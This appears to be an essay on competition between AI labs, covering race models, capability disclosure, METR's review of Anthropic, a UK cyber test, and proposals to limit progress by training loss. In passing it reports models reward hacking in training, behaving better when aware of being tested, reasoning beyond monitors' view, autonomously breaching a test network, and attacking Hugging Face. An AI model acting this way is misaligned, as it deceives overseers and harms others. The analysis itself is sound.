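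The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how much a small lead counts. A lead of 0.2 gives about a 77 per cent chance of winning at *m* = 6 and about a 98 per cent chance at *m* = 20. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. If a small lead doesn't settle the race, a team gains little by cutting corners to get one, even when it can see that its rival is close.

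AI labs fit either case, depending on how far ahead one looks. Labs have lost the top spot on the leaderboard and regained it within days, and a lab in second place still sells billions of dollars' worth of AI, so ordinary competition doesn't look very decisive. It would become much more decisive if the first lab to automate its research could then pull away from the rest. Labs that expect this have more reason to hurry when they learn that a rival is close. The same demonstration could therefore be fairly harmless in 2023 and dangerous in 2027.

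### Sputnik, missiles and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases. The American government gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then made the programme urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. They use this as an example of a close race that became riskier once both sides could see it. In contrast, South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match them.

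Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to show how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers think the Americans might have held back if the Soviet leaders had proved their claims.

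That interpretation is doubtful, because Sputnik went up on a rocket designed as a long-range missile. The launch publicly demonstrated Soviet missile technology, and the Americans hurried to build both satellites and missiles. The cases also differ in many ways besides what each side knew. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, could hardly have started a nuclear race even if they had seen its weapons.

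### Where the models fit labs badly

In both models a demonstration only conveys information. It can't bring in money, attract recruits or show a rival which line of research works, so it doesn't change any team's capability. The models also assume the information is true, whereas a real lab learns about its rivals from edited videos and selected scores, and may hurry to close a gap that doesn't exist. This gives labs some reason to make demonstrations more accurate, even if they don't make fewer of them, for example by reporting failures as well as successes, as the mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI has asked.

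The basic race models also assume that there is one finish line and that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face when no one had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, and find that safety falls further. Each team then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but has only partial control over whether a disaster happens.

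Finally, in the models, every precaution slows a lab down. That is roughly true of a longer test before launch, but less true of work that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably, since customers will pay for that. The models are useful for showing that more information can help or hurt, but nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for real labs, so a lab can't use the percentages to decide what to do.

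### Keeping the models out of sight

A lab that wanted to avoid alarming its rivals could stop announcing models it isn't ready to sell. This would remove one reason for others to hurry, but the lab could still use those models itself. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese AI news outlet, gives figures Anthropic published in December for three models it had never released. The figures include pretraining loss, where lower is better, and a capability score from Anthropic's version of the combined benchmark index.

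| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| Fable 5.2, the strongest released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic's best internal model, which it was already using, was almost seven points ahead of anything the public could use, a bigger gain than the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. If AI is speeding up AI research, hiding a strong model could leave the race as fast as before while giving everyone outside the lab less warning.

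The case for hiding methods is better than the case for hiding capabilities. A rival can start copying a method as soon as it learns it, but if it learns only what a new model can do, it still has to work out how to build one. Anthropic gave this reason when it withheld evidence from the public version of METR's assessment in November 2026. The company also benefits commercially from keeping its methods secret, so its decision would make sense even if it didn't care about the pace of the industry.

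### Letting a few outsiders see the evidence

The same assessment shows how a lab can give evidence to a vetted audience without giving it to rivals. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's researchers examined internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's staff, from 12 August to 29 October. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

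Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. In METR's main analysis, benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions.

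The public learned something from this access that it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In a public report in August, Anthropic had called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That number was technically consistent with the public statement, but a reader would probably have imagined something lower.

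More importantly, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with the company about whether its mid-July models had crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR thought they might already have, though it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The main objection to vetted disclosure is that the public has to trust the reviewers. METR said where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it couldn't show what was missing. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Hobbes made a similar complaint about the Royal Society, whose members decided who could come in and watch.

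METR has some protection against pressure. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But labs give it access to their models and free use of them, and an evaluator that upset a lab might not be given access again. A second group with the same access could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to rivals. Anthropic could also promise to publish the missing evidence later, once its methods are out of date.

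Anthropic also gained from the arrangement. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and METR, a trusted outsider, had just reported that the lab was developing AI twice as fast as before. Investors could read that as good news, even if regulators could read it as a warning. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace at the time. That makes it more believable that METR reached the finding independently.

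### Tests that a government designs

An outside body can also design the demonstration. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

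This avoids some of the weaknesses of a lab's own demonstration. OpenAI did not choose the network, and the institute reported how many attempts the model had made. If the attempts were independent and the model's true success rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would have been less than 5 per cent. The institute also disclosed conditions that made the task easier. It had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version against a real company would face a harder task.

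Defenders could use the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. But that headline could almost be an advertisement for OpenAI, and a success in a government's test is more convincing than one in the company's own. Independent tests make demonstrations more accurate, but not necessarily less exciting to rivals.

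Once several labs' models can defeat the network, journalists may also start comparing how many hours each one took. The quickest run, at a little over five hours, already gives labs a time to beat. The institute could discourage this by reporting only whether a model had passed a danger threshold, but defenders would then lose details that help them judge how urgent the problem is. Few outsiders can repeat the test anyway, since they would need both the network and a model without its safeguards.

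### A speed limit based on training loss

Labs that want to slow down together need a way to measure how fast they are progressing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss and published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

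A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its loss is

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.693. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and log-perplexity is the loss itself.

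In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki suggested that labs promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He expected major new capabilities once the log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data fell to between 0.68 and 0.70.

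That range was close. OpenAI's latest internal model had already reached 0.732, 机器之心 reports. Cotra and Denain had found that the figure was falling by about 0.156 a year, so at that rate OpenAI would enter the range after

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years,

or about two and a half months, and leave it after about four. If the labs wanted to set their first limit there, they would have until roughly February or March 2027 to agree on it. The trend could easily change, but a replacement for monitoring written reasoning seems unlikely to arrive that quickly.

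Comparing labs is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.2 on an average word, the one that splits the word into 1.5 tokens will have a loss of 0.8 per token, and the one that splits it into two will have a loss of 0.6. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic too early. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct and that they weren't proposing a specific rule.

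### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the data but argued against relying on loss as a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. In OpenAI's figures, too, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observed that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a speed limit based on loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

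He also thought labs could manipulate the number too easily. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. 机器之心 describes several of the methods Kaplan mentions, such as changing how training winds down or adding a second training goal, which would make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so the manipulation would barely affect a lab's sales. To get a worse score on an index of finished abilities, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.

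His remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. A model that finds a way to earn a reward without doing the task properly may learn to behave badly elsewhere.

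As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell as the models grew, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so stronger pretraining seemed to go with better behaviour. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary and conceded that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which was OpenAI's main worry.

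A limit based on Anthropic's index would have stopped Anthropic first, since Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public could use them. Still, the scores give some reason to take Kaplan's objections at face value, even though each lab might be expected to prefer the measure that suits it.

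### When a speed limit becomes a ranking

People had already begun using loss to compare labs before anyone had agreed to limit it. Sam Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Within two weeks, Anthropic had published its own curve. 机器之心 led its story with the strength of the three unreleased Claude models, and some readers wanted Google to publish next. A proposal for slowing down had led to a new kind of capability demonstration, in which labs showed off models that nobody outside could use.

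The publicity might discourage labs from manipulating their reported loss. A lab facing a limit wants its loss to look high, but a public ranking would give it a reason to make the loss look low. If investors and recruits pay attention to the curves, a lab that made its loss look worse to stay within the limit would also appear to be falling behind. That would weaken Kaplan's argument that labs lose nothing by manipulating the measure. The two pressures are unlikely to balance exactly, and a ranking could also tempt labs to improve their scores just when they were supposed to stop.

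Publishing a smooth curve that connects training loss to new abilities may also increase the pressure to race, by making AI labs more confident about what it takes to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues think competitors treat a race as more decisive once they have that confidence. In 1940, when estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed still varied enormously, scientists on several sides were publishing their results. Once the Americans and British were sure a bomb was possible, they spent heavily and gave less priority to safety.

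### Measuring the research instead

Anthropic had proposed different measures in September, after Amodei called for a slower pace. The measures, described in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Because they concern how models are made, they could reveal that a lab was speeding up before it had anything to demonstrate.

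The amount of research done by AI is hard to define. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both numbers could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result. But a lab could publish the twelvefold figure to impress investors or the twofold one to reassure officials. Measures of oversight have a similar weakness, since a person can approve an agent's decision without understanding it.

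Computing power is easier to check because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. Anthropic called it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Deciding which computing to count is harder. Laws in California and New York single out developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, and most Claude models released in 2026 used less. Kaplan thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

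In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for limiting all the computing a lab does, and against limiting how capable its models may be. A lab held below a capability limit can keep finding better methods, and may leap forward when the limit ends. A cap on all computing would cover the experiments that produce those methods. It would also favour whichever lab got the most out of each chip, and by Kaplan's account Anthropic does very well with modest training runs.

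Kaplan wants labs to keep using pretraining loss as an early warning, but also to track the abilities of finished models, skill at evading monitors and the speed-up from AI research. Under his proposal, outside evaluators working inside the labs would test unreleased models, and labs would wait a set period before using a new model for research. Labs would find it harder to manipulate all of these measures at once, but they would also have more numbers to choose from when they wanted to boast.

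### Agreeing to slow down together

The formula *s* = *d*/*e* suggests that reducing enmity would make the race safer, regardless of what each team knows. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In their model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, whereas secrecy reduces it only in some races. They add that teams that trust each other could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow.

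Competitors who agree to limit what they make can break American antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Labs that agreed to delay their models for safety would be making a similar argument. An agreement on how to test models would probably carry less legal risk, since companies in many industries set common technical standards and the Court left room for rules that make competition work better.

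Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could use individually, each adopting the same limits. That may be easier to defend than a contract, although courts can infer an agreement from what companies say to one another and then do. It would also be weaker, because a lab that has made only its own promise can withdraw it when a rival moves ahead, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A law setting the limits would avoid both problems and would also bind labs that had never volunteered.

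An agreement that slows every lab equally helps the leader most, as Karpf objected when Amodei proposed one. A limit on capability is less unfair, because the leader reaches it first and the others can catch up while it waits. But catching up shrinks the gap *d*, and in the race model a smaller gap means less safety. If the limit then ended on a date everyone knew, several nearly equal labs would start racing again at the same time, in the conditions that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.
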